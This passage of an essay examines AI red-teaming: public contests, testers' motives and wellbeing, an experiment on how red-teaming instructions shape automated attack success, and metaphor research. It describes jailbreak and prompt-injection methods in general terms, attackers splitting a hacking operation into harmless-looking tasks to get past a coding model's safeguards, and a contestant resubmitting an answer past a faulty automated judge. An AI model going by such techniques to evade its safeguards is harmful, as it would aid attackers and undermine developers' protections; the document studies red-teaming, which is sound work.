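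Prizes also divide money differently from wages. The three graphics cards at DEF CON were together worth about $13,500, and the other 2,241 participants won nothing. Employed testers are paid even on days when they find no problems.

### Gray Swan's arena

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, opened an online contest called the Arena in September 2024. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company opened a redesigned version on October 20, 2026, along with its largest competition so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes.

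The competition was about prompt injections hidden in material that an AI agent comes across during a task, such as a web page. Sponsors and organisers had chosen this kind of failure in advance, much as at DEF CON, though this one matters a great deal to companies whose agents browse the web. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios every week until November 2, all in simulated environments. The rules required a person to direct any AI agent involved, and barred anyone who ignored an agent's misbehaviour from this and future competitions.

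The move from chatbots to agents has also changed who can compete. The most successful player in the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at tricking models. Matt Fredrikson, who runs Gray Swan, told Kahn that setting up attacks on agents takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's online community, but Fredrikson said that number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep members interested.

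This is partly why the new Arena offers certificates and beginner exercises that stay open between competitions. The best players may be invited to work on tests for clients. Gray Swan also runs private arenas, where participants sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models with their usual protections removed. The public contest therefore also trains and recruits testers, and a player who starts for fun may later be barred by contract from discussing what they find.

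Governments have organised contests with other aims. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes a contest about cultural stereotypes in everyday use, in English and regional languages. Participants came from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific, with over 300 more online. Players needed to know how people in their own country talk about each other, knowledge that would not earn points in a contest to extract passwords.

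### What observers can see

The observers at DEF CON saw the queues, the 50-minute limit and the fixed list of challenges, all of which affected what participants tried. They also noticed that nearly every conversation among the experts, on stage and in the hallways, was about what AI red-teaming should include. An interviewer might have got the same answers, but could not have known that people kept raising the subject unprompted.

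However, observation would not have revealed Zuri's mixed feelings, and Singh and colleagues publish much more from their interviews than from what they saw. They interviewed only five DEF CON participants, so they can't say how common Zuri's doubts or Amari's enthusiasm were. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, one of the two organisations behind their study, had also helped to host the event. The researchers disclose this connection, which probably got them better access but also gave them a stake in what they were observing.

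People at public events may differ from employed testers in important ways. Many came to DEF CON because they already liked hacking, and others came because an organisation had paid for the trip. They chose their challenges, left after 50 minutes and didn't risk delaying a product launch. Contestants and employed testers both have to convince someone when they find a flaw, but a contest judge is there to hear about it, while a manager may not welcome the news.

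## Testers' own accounts: manipulating something that answers back

Valen Tagliabue, a tester whom Jamie Bartlett profiled in the *Guardian* on 29 April 2026, felt euphoric after a success and wept the next day. A contest scoreboard would show only the success. First-person accounts also describe how the work feels, but they don't always explain why, and the tears could have had several causes.

What a model writes may upset a tester, and so may the cruel part they played to get it. A tester may also feel that they have mistreated the model. Only this last feeling seems to depend on how the tester sees the model, because to feel guilty towards it, they have to see it as something they can wrong, at least while the conversation lasts. A description of torture is horrible to read, and imitating a white supremacist for an afternoon is unpleasant, whether or not the tester thinks the model has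 a mind.

Public accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that testers see themselves in at least three ways. The table simplifies these views, and its last row is an inference from what psychologists and interrogators do.

| Self-image | What the model is | Whom the tester serves | What counts as good work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker | A system with rules to get around | Its developer, and so its users | Finding a weakness and reporting it |
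| Opponent of restrictions | Something its makers have confined | Users and the public | Getting past the limits and publishing how |
| Psychologist or interrogator | Something with habits a tester can learn | The one they question, or whoever wants the answer | Understanding a reaction, or getting the answer |

### A hacker at play

Joey Melo attacks AI systems for the security company CrowdStrike. In SecurityWeek's *Hacker Conversations*, he traces his interest to the shooting game Counter-Strike. As a child he edited the game's files to rename the computer-controlled players, speed up his characters and recolour their uniforms. He enjoyed this more than playing the game "as it's supposed to be played".

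Melo's interviewer, Kevin Townsend, sees the same impulse in Melo's present job, which Townsend describes as bending AI to your will without changing the source code. That fits prompting well, since a tester at a chat window can't edit files and has to work through the conversation. It fits Counter-Strike less well, because Melo did edit that game's files. The phrase is Townsend's, so it is weaker evidence of how Melo thinks than the childhood story.

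Melo was working as a penetration tester and teaching himself about AI in his spare time when the security company Pangea launched a prompt injection contest in March 2025. He entered because he likes to have an objective, and spent the whole month on it, doing more research each time an attack failed and then trying again. He beat every level, and Pangea hired him that June. IT Brew's *Cybersecurity tester Joey Melo wants to break your AI with a prompt* (2025) describes the job as an indirect result of his getting a password out of a model. CrowdStrike bought Pangea later that year.

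He begins by finding out what a chatbot is for and at what point it starts refusing requests, a step security professionals call enumeration. He also has a checklist of about 15 kinds of problem. One item is whether false statements that users keep repeating can end up in a model's training data.

But he starts with questions that would suit a job interview, asking a chatbot about its role, why it is there and how it is trying to help. To explain why changing the context can work, he imagines the model thinking "Oh, okay" and deciding that the old rules no longer apply. This may be just a quick way to explain a complicated process. Still, he describes his work as a game with rules and also finds it natural to talk about his opponent's reasoning.

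Melo judges his work by ordinary security standards. He reports flaws so developers can fix them and would not sell them to criminals, because he believes virtue lies in being able to cause harm and choosing not to. He says jailbreaking has become much harder in the past two years, partly because testers like him disclose their methods. He doubts that AI will ever be completely secure, any more than the internet will, because each new feature brings new weaknesses.

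Nothing in the interview suggests that the work distresses him. He calls himself obsessive, and Townsend mostly writes about fun and control. However, an interview series about hackers' careers and methods isn't designed to find out whether the work distresses them.

### Setting models free

Melo also told SecurityWeek that the game of jailbreaking is "basically to liberate the bot", by which he seems to have meant little more than removing its constraints. The pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator sees liberation as the purpose of the work.

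Pliny appeared on Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025) with John V. Both belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers who test AI systems. The hosts asked Pliny whether liberation was central to what he did or just a party trick. "It's what motivates me," he said. He expects people and models to become so closely connected that neither will be free unless both are. He also cares about freedom of speech and information.

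Much of this argument could hold even if models feel nothing, since limits on a model may also limit people who do much of their thinking with its help. But Pliny calls the effect of heavy safety measures "lobotomization" and refers to models as "these entities". He says that writing jailbreaks is 99% intuition and that a tester tries to form "a bond" with the model so that they can explore together, though he qualifies "bond" with "if you will". It is unclear whether he thinks he is helping the model or only its users.

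He also compares a model to an endless library where defenders keep closing sections to the public and attackers find longer ladders and new places to put them. He thinks the public has a right to the books, and that a good tester helps people reach more of them faster. He said the measure that matters to him is "speed of exploration", and he doesn't much care whether a company can block one category of dangerous answers.

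He argues that the restrictions developers add make models less capable and less creative, and that models from companies that care less about restrictions seem to do better for their size. This comparison is weak because such companies may differ in many other ways. A better test would compare the same model with and without the restrictions.

Pliny's other main argument is that an experienced attacker who meets a restriction will switch to another model. This is a serious objection if an equally good unrestricted model is available. But the podcast also covered a case that partly contradicts it. Anthropic had reported that attackers used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a hacking operation by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless. They got past the model's protections, which supports Pliny's low opinion of such protections. Yet they made the effort to do so when they could have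 used another model, so restrictions on the best models may at least slow attackers down.

BT6's paid work is less radical than Pliny's name suggests. Pliny said the group avoids contracts that involve restricting a model or changing its personality. It looks for weaknesses in the software around the model, such as one that would let an AI agent leak someone's credit card number, and recommends fixing that software before retraining anything. John V wants to protect models from bad actors and the public from rogue models, aims that most company red teams could also claim.

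The same person can be both a hacker and an opponent of restrictions, since John V named Melo as a member of BT6. Hackers and opponents of restrictions might still disagree about what should happen to their results. John V said that AI security start-ups collect material from the group's online community, which has about 40,000 members, to build their own protections. Melo would presumably be pleased if a published jailbreak helped a developer block it, whereas Pliny wants the jailbreak to remain useful to the public.

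### A quarrel over who benefits

Pliny's dispute with Anthropic shows how much it can matter whom testers think they are serving. By his account, he had passed about half of the eight levels in the company's public jailbreak challenge when the page stopped giving him new questions. He resubmitted an old answer, and the automated judge kept accepting it until he reached the closing message. He posted a public explanation and a video. Anthropic replied that it had fixed a fault in the page, that nobody had won yet and that people were welcome to keep trying.

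Pliny asked what he would get out of starting again. Anthropic was collecting attacks from the public for free, and he refused to continue unless it released them for everyone to study. The company added a bounty of $20,000 or $30,000 (he gave both figures) but did not release the data, so he stayed out. Zuri, the student who took part at DEF CON, had also suspected companies of harvesting data. Unlike Pliny, who was famous, she would probably have gone unnoticed if she had refused.

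A tester who saw himself as working for the developer might have taken the bounty, reported the faulty judge as an extra finding and been satisfied. But this is only Pliny's account, and he has a reputation for independence to protect.

BT6 also seems slightly less strict in practice than its reputation suggests. According to Latent Space's written introduction to the episode, the group isn't interested in work if it can't make the data public. But in the conversation, John V said the group accepts secrecy if a company insists on it and refusing would mean missing the chance to test the company's newest technology. "We're open source up until we can't be," John V said. This account is more believable because it is less flattering to the group.

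Journalists and podcast hosts also choose people who make good stories. A tester who checks a shop's chatbot for wrong refund rules and enjoys the work is unlikely to be profiled. The accounts from Tagliabue, Melo and Pliny show that testers can experience the work very differently, but not how common each experience is.

### Understanding a model in order to use it

Tagliabue's approach is closer to a psychologist's or an interrogator's. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier article in which a tester similarly describes the work as "a strategic dance with the AI" that depends on understanding how it "thinks". The quotation marks around "thinks" suggest some embarrassment about the word, but the method still requires close attention to how the AI reacts.

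Psychologists and interrogators both pay this kind of attention, but a psychologist usually tries to help the person they are listening to, while an interrogator wants information for someone else. A red-teamer generally has the interrogator's aim but may have to listen as patiently as a psychologist, and using a person's trust in this way would be a betrayal.

Testers who get caught up in their own performance may feel that they are betraying someone, especially when the model's replies sound hurt or frightened, while those who treat the comparison as a technique have no reason to feel this way. A sense of betrayal would explain euphoria followed by tears, but so would exhaustion, or a night spent thinking about what the model had written. Pliny's view might make the same tester feel better, because someone who believes they are freeing a model can regard the manipulation as help.

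### What researchers have measured

In a version of their essay titled *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), Gillespie and colleagues wrote that there was little empirical research on how red-teaming affects testers psychologically. They noted that testers may have to study hateful groups before they can imitate them, and need what they called an "antagonistic imagination".

Pendse and colleagues build on this to argue that testers do a distinct kind of work, which they call interactional labour. A tester plays a malicious user, thinks of harms that user could cause, records the model's output, and repeats the process. They argue that taking part in this way carries risks that content moderation doesn't. They collected no new data from testers, so they rely on evidence gathered by others.

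Some of that evidence comes directly from testers. In an interview study by Zhang and others (separate from the workshop plan *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*), people reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance, or constant alertness to danger. They also described moral injury, the guilt and shame people may feel after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is wrong. Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong wrote about their own red-teaming in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024, and described an image of a severed head that they knew they would remember for far too long. These accounts are good evidence that the work harms some people, but they can't show how many.

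Anthropic also measured the well-being of the people in its early red-teaming study in several ways, and they generally felt positive about the work. This is consistent with the interviews, because people who find such tasks distressing may do fewer of them or leave, and a few weeks of occasional attacks is different from a full-time job.

The rest of the evidence concerns other activities. Pendse and colleagues cite studies in which US veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after accounting for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. These findings support the idea that taking part can be worse than watching, but they come from activities in which people or animals were actually killed.

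An experiment by Slater and colleagues is much closer to red-teaming. They recreated Stanley Milgram's obedience study in virtual reality. An experimenter asked participants to give a virtual woman increasingly strong electric shocks whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real, but showed physical and behavioural signs of stress anyway. When she communicated only through text, the stress was weaker but still clearly above their normal level.

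This makes it harder to say that guilt depends on how a tester sees the model. Participants could have correctly said that nobody was being hurt, yet their bodies reacted anyway. Similarly, a tester who firmly believes a model is just a program may still feel bad about tormenting it. Guilt may depend as much on what the tester sees and hears during the conversation as on what they would say about models afterwards.

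The experiment doesn't separate guilt towards the learner from discomfort at playing a cruel role, because giving shocks involves both. Stress during an experiment is also much less serious than lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues draw a reasonable analogy between the two, but no participant had to repeat the experiment every day for a year.

### Being good at being bad

Pendse and colleagues draw on Zhang's interviews to report that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they felt about themselves. One content worker called the job "scarring their brain for money". Selinger and Leong's article also mentions the worry that being good at this work shows the tester has a sinister imagination.

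These people seem more ashamed of what their skill implies about them than of how they treated the model. A tester who thinks cruel ideas come only from cruel people will feel worse after each success. Melo can be proud of the same ability because he thinks virtue means having it and not using it for harm. How testers see their own part in the work may therefore affect how much strain they feel when playing a cruel role, even if they all agree that the model is a machine.

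It is also possible that the best testers do more of the work and see more of its worst results. To check this, researchers would have to compare testers who had done similar amounts of similar work.

### Borrowing protection from other jobs

Pendse and colleagues match each part of a tester's job with another occupation and look at how people in that occupation protect themselves.

| Part of the tester's job | Comparable occupation | Examples of protection |
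|---|---|---|
| Playing a malicious user | Actors | A routine for leaving the role, and talking about it afterwards |
| Thinking of possible harms | Therapists | Varied assignments and a sense of common purpose |
| Recording what the model produced | Conflict photographers | Personal limits on exposure, and rituals before and after |
| Doing it repeatedly | Content moderators | Support from colleagues, and news of what the work achieved |

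Some actors who played patients with depression or cancer to train medical students developed similar symptoms. Drama teachers recommend "de-roling", or deliberately separating oneself from a character after a performance. A tester could do something similar by imagining the malicious user as a separate person who works alongside them, or by attacking models only from a separate computer profile. Teams could also discuss both how an attack worked and how it felt.

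Conflict photographers compare disturbing pictures to radiation, which does more damage as the dose increases. Each photographer learns their own warning signs, such as drinking more, crying easily, feeling sick or doubting the purpose of journalism, and looks at fewer pictures when they appear. Before looking at the material, some imagine putting on a raincoat or sitting behind bulletproof glass.

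The evidence about support at work comes from content moderators. In one study, those who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those whose employers offered mental health services. Employers who offer these services may treat their staff better in general, which could explain the lower distress. Moderators who used the services were not significantly less distressed, but people may seek counselling when they feel worst, so this doesn't show that counselling fails. Some moderators avoided counsellors because they feared that their employer would find out what they said, or that the details would traumatise the counsellor. Pendse and colleagues therefore suggest independent support, writing exercises and paid colleagues with experience of the work.

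Contractors may have no health insurance through the job. One moderator had to ask full-time employees at her company for money to see a psychiatrist. Confidentiality agreements can also stop testers from discussing what they found, though Pendse and colleagues think the agreements may not cover how the work made testers feel. The researchers propose that testers from different companies talk to each other about those feelings, perhaps through a professional body like the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Such a body could also bargain for recovery time and health insurance.

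Pendse and colleagues also recommend changing how organisations talk about the work. Training could present red-teaming as playfulness and creativity, or as "bearing witness" to harm on behalf of the people AI might hurt. This could help testers who are ashamed of being good at the job. But a new description is cheaper than shorter hours or health insurance, and an employer might be tempted to offer nothing else. Pendse and colleagues want the other changes too, and say that organisations should tell testers which safety features resulted from their work. Without such results, "bearing witness" would have meant little to someone like P8 in China, whose leaders stopped his team's test.

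These proposals deal better with disturbing material and cruel roles than with guilt towards the model. De-roling reminds testers that they aren't the abuser they pretended to be, but a tester who feels sorry for the model may accept this and still regret what they did to it. Telling them that the model isn't real may not help much either, since the participants in Slater's experiment already knew that the woman they were shocking wasn't real.

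Pendse and colleagues expect some of these problems to grow. If software takes over the more ordinary attacks, people may have to spend more of their time on the most extreme ones. Voice-based models may also be harder to test comfortably. Content moderators found that turning off the sound was one of the best ways to make disturbing videos bearable, but testers can't do that when they have to judge how a model speaks.

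## Experiments on whether descriptions change results

Pendse and colleagues did not test whether presenting red-teaming as playful, or as bearing witness, would change how anyone felt or worked, which only an experiment could show. The closest experiment on red-teaming varied the instructions given to language models, not people. Experiments on metaphor used people, but asked them about crime or holidays.

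### How instructions vary

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) begins by reviewing 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 automated, and identifies thirteen ways in which instructions vary. Four concern the text itself: its length, how narrowly it names a risk, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. Most of the others concern the exercise, such as the testers' expertise, time limit and pay, and who judges the results.

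Human red-teamers usually get a goal and some rules about what they must not do, whereas designers of automated attackers usually begin by giving the software a role, such as "expert red-teaming assistant", and often add that no ethical limits apply to it. Automated red-teaming therefore relies on descriptions of the tester, though designers rarely explain what they mean by "expert". According to Feffer and colleagues, nobody has tested whether this kind of role-playing makes attacks more successful, and their own experiment didn't vary it.

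### 22,500 attacks

The experiment started from five real sets of instructions, all written for people.

| Source | The task as described | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Make an AI assistant "behave badly" | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | Get a bot to use offensive language | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a Korean university | Join the "Red Team" on a mission | 73 | No | No |
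| Gray Swan | Test a system as you would for a client | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Compete to make AI agents fail | 373 | Yes | Yes |

A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each of five texts to target one of three kinds of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm or psychological harm) at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the general version named only that category, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added the example of instructions for making a particular poison. This produced 45 sets of instructions.

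The same model then wrote 100 prompts for each set and refined them with a standard automated method. The researchers ran the prompts against five models with downloadable weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks (45 sets × 100 prompts × 5 models), of which 20,812 remained after they removed technical failures. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each reply from 1 to 10, and 6 or more counted as a success.

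About 17% of the attacks succeeded. The table shows the success rate for each kind of harm and level of detail.

| Harm | General | Intermediate | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, very general and very specific instructions both led to more successes than intermediate ones, but only psychological harm followed this pattern. For the other two harms, more detail meant fewer successes, so a team that followed the overall result when writing instructions would often be wrong.

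Adding detail also changed the subject. The general version of "loss of autonomy" was about people's control over their own decisions and identity. The intermediate version was about copyright, and the specific one asked for a long passage from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Some of these things are probably easier to get out of a model than others.

Short instructions succeeded 18.0% of the time, medium-length ones 14.9%, and long ones 19.2%. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, short instructions did better than both medium-length and long ones. Instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions with definitions of harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those without.

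Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger a refusal. They also suggest that short instructions let the attacker rely on its training, that long ones give it material to build on, and that medium ones restrict it without helping enough. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

### Was it the wording?

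The researchers call their result a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman used the term in 1981 for people responding differently to mathematically equivalent problems that were worded differently. In this experiment, changing the harm or its level of detail changed the problem itself. Length, examples and definitions are closer to framing in the original sense, but the researchers did not vary these separately, and they mostly changed along with the five texts. The experiment therefore gives good causal evidence about the effect of the content of instructions, but much weaker evidence about the effect of their presentation.

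The Gray Swan text was for security professionals attacking a computer network, and it fits a chatbot badly. When the model rewrote it for copyright, the new version included an instruction to scan for exposed files, and some of the resulting prompts asked a chatbot to analyse network traffic. The text had no examples, and the researchers use one of its versions to illustrate medium-length instructions. If it did badly because it didn't suit chatbots, both medium length and a lack of examples could look harmful. Deleting only the examples from Anthropic's text would be a much better test of whether examples help.

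Feffer and colleagues also compared the size of the effects. Changing the model under attack typically multiplied the odds of success by 1.31, and changing the kind of harm by 1.24. The remaining differences between the five texts multiplied them by 1.16. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%, 20% and 19% respectively. The researchers conclude that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of model.

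That conclusion depends on which models they compared. Adding an unnamed frontier model as a sixth target raised the typical effect of changing the model from 1.31 to about 5.7, because the frontier model resisted attacks much better than the other five. Different instructions could easily reorder a ranking of similar models, but they are less likely to hide the gap between a weakly protected model and a strongly protected one.

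The results for the frontier model were also less consistent than they appear in the paper's main text. When the researchers analysed attacks on that model alone, level of detail, examples and definitions still had significant effects, but length, the strongest predictor in the main experiment, did not (*p* = 0.33, meaning a difference at least this large would occur 33% of the time if length had no effect).

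In a further test, a version of the frontier model replaced GLM-4.7-Flash as the writer of the instructions and attacks. More attacks succeeded, and detail and length mattered again. The effects of examples and definitions went in the same direction as before, but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.08 and 0.18). They became clearly significant only when the researchers dropped the part of their statistical model that allowed for other differences between the five texts. The researchers argue that this part overlapped too much with examples and definitions to be separated from them. They are right about the overlap, but dropping that part doesn't solve the problem, because the 15,807 attacks still came from only five original texts. More attacks from the same texts can't show which feature of a text made the difference.

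The attackers' limitations also matter. Some of GLM-4.7-Flash's first drafts weren't attacks. One asked for an explanation of climate change, and another for a coffee-shop logo. A person given the same instructions would probably have understood their purpose, but might have skimmed the 373-word version. Feffer and colleagues say their simulations are no substitute for research with people.

The findings are, however, directly useful for automated red-teaming. An attack success rate is hard to interpret without the instructions that produced it. Feffer and colleagues recommend that testers publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions. They also point out that finding few harms of one kind may reflect the instructions as much as the model.

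One comparison in the paper is closer to the question of metaphor. It involves two attacks with the same harm, level of detail and target. The attack based on Gray Swan's text, which is about security testing, cast the model as a moderator using a monitoring tool to scan a forum for users in distress. The attack based on Anthropic's text, which is about conversation, cast it as a therapist talking to a client. We would expect this difference if the description of the task affected how the attacker approached it. But the researchers chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

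### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on whether a metaphor changes people's decisions are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report about rising crime in a city. The report called crime a "beast" for some readers and a "virus" for others. Those who read "beast" were more likely to want to catch and punish criminals, while those who read "virus" leaned more towards social reform. When asked what had influenced them, people tended to cite the crime figures, not the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported a similar effect when people chose from a list of policies instead of suggesting their own.

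In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) thought the design allowed other explanations. In four experiments, they added a version without a metaphor, removed other metaphors that might have supported the main one, and measured people's political preferences before they read the report. They found no overall effect of the metaphor, even in the largest experiment.

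Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the other three experiments were too small, with as few as 36 people in a group, and that people now saw one of the policies differently. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure law enforcement), people had rated neighbourhood watch programmes 59 in 2011 but only 37 by late 2014. They combined the largest of Steen and colleagues' experiments with a new one of their own. When they counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement, the virus metaphor seemed to make people favour enforcement, the opposite of the original finding. When they counted it as reform, the original effect returned, with enforcement chosen by 34.0% of people who read the beast metaphor and 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor.

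The reclassification was reasonable, because a separate group had rated the policies, but a result that reverses when researchers reclassify one answer is fragile. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment with only two options, more police patrols or better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of people who read about crime as a beast and 53.4% of those who read about it as a virus (*p* = 0.04). The gap between Republicans and Democrats was about 22 percentage points, nearly three times the 7.6-point gap between the two groups of readers.

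A single word can probably change some people's choices slightly. If this holds for red-teaming, testers' training and existing beliefs probably matter more than a metaphor on an instruction sheet. Unlike the readers of the crime report, testers also get feedback. Someone who thinks of a model as a fortress and keeps failing to break in may eventually try friendly persuasion. Feedback could weaken a metaphor's effect this way, although an early success might strengthen it.

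About a third of the people in these later experiments couldn't remember which metaphor they had read, but it seemed to influence them as much as it did the others. Asking testers whether a metaphor affects their work may therefore not reveal much.

### Toddlers, executives and trust

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested metaphors for AI systems. Participants planned a holiday with what they believed was a chatbot, but trained customer-support workers wrote the replies. Each of four groups read that the bot was modelled on a different kind of person: a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a trained professional or a "shrewd travel executive". A fifth group got no metaphor. The workers did not know which description each participant had read.

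People who expected a bot with little competence rated the same service more highly after using it. Their average willingness to keep using it was 4.25 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.42 for people who expected a competent bot. They probably judged the bot against their expectations, so booking a flight seemed impressive if they expected it to be as capable as a toddler.

In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, conversations with a bot whose metaphor suggested warmth, such as the toddler, averaged 101 words, against 82 for a colder one, and lasted about four minutes longer. Participants also tended to ask the warmer bots more questions and explore what they could do. The researchers' summary of the conversations, that expectations changed but behaviour didn't, is therefore only partly true, though the different groups did use similar kinds of words. A red team would want this kind of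 exploration from its testers, so a friendly description might help, even though attackers usually talk about breaking in. The holiday task also had fixed goals, and the researchers thought open-ended conversations might show larger differences.

Khadpe and colleagues also discuss two Microsoft chatbots built on the same underlying technology. Microsoft described Xiaoice as an "empathetic ear" and Tay as an AI with "no chill". Xiaoice attracted millions of users, while Microsoft withdrew Tay after people deliberately provoked it. Tay's description may have invited the provocation, but the two bots also had different users in different countries, and Khadpe and colleagues accept that metaphor can't fully explain the different outcomes.

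Describing a system in human terms doesn't reliably make people trust it more. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of imaginary AI products. In each pair, one description used human terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other avoided them. The researchers randomly varied which product got which kind of description. When people chose the product they would trust for their own use, they picked the one described in human terms 51% of the time, which was not a significant preference.

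However, people preferred human wording for personal assistants and recommendation systems, and in one of the two studies they preferred plain wording for drones. Age also made some difference. With so many comparisons, a few of these differences could be due to chance, but the preference for personal assistants appeared in both studies. People's comments were mostly about what each product did and how much harm a mistake could cause. One participant trusted AI more to transport goods than to transport people.

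A machine's humanlike features may influence people more than descriptions of it do. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026) cites an experiment by Waytz and colleagues in which people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had humanlike features. Testers work with a model that already talks like a person, so telling them to think of it as a machine may have little effect once the conversation starts.

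### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave human testers different descriptions of the same red-teaming task. A useful experiment would randomly assign testers to descriptions of the model as a fortress, a person, a character that a prompt can summon, or a landscape to search, with a fifth group getting a plain description. Every group would have the same goal, rules, time limit, pay and model. The length of the instructions and any examples would also be the same, to avoid the problem with the results from the five texts.

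The researchers would first have to try out the descriptions on other people to check whether some are more vivid than others. In the crime research, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that replacing a metaphor with a plain word such as "problem" also changed how vivid the text was. The demon description might make testers try harder simply because it is more exciting than the landscape one. The researchers should also ask participants beforehand how they think about language models, and assign beginners and experienced testers to descriptions separately, since experienced testers may already have firm ideas.

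Each participant could do two tasks: the secret-word guessing game and a more open task, such as finding out how a homework tutor might harm a student. A description may matter more in the second task because testers have to decide for themselves what to look for.

The most basic measure would be what the testers type. People who don't know which description each tester received would classify the messages to see, for instance, whether testers who think of the model as a person use more persuasion. If the groups use the same methods, the description probably hasn't changed the attacks. If the methods differ, researchers would check whether the results also differ by comparing how many testers succeed, how many attempts they need and how many different failures they find.

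The researchers should also compare the repairs that testers recommend, since that advice affects the developer long after the test. Independent judges should rate how serious each failure is, because Khadpe and colleagues' results suggest that a description can change people's opinion of a system even when its performance stays the same. Asking testers about guilt and distress right after the test and again the next day would show whether describing the model as a person makes the work harder to bear. The researchers should publish their rules for classifying methods and failures before they see any results, to avoid another argument like the one about neighbourhood watch.

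If half of the testers given a plain description win the guessing game, the experiment would need about 385 testers in each group, or more than 1,900 for five groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. Detecting a difference as small as the last one in the crime experiments would take about 660 in each group. Having each tester send a hundred prompts would measure that tester's performance more precisely but would not make up for having fewer testers.

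These numbers are large for a laboratory study but not for a public event. The 2023 exercise at DEF CON had enough participants, and the organisers could have printed different descriptions on the instruction cards. An online game like Gandalf could randomly show new players different introductions.

To study longer-term effects, a company that regularly trains new testers could randomly assign each group to an introductory course, then compare the groups' reports over the following year. It would have to keep the groups apart, because testers who share an office would soon pick up each other's metaphors and prompts.
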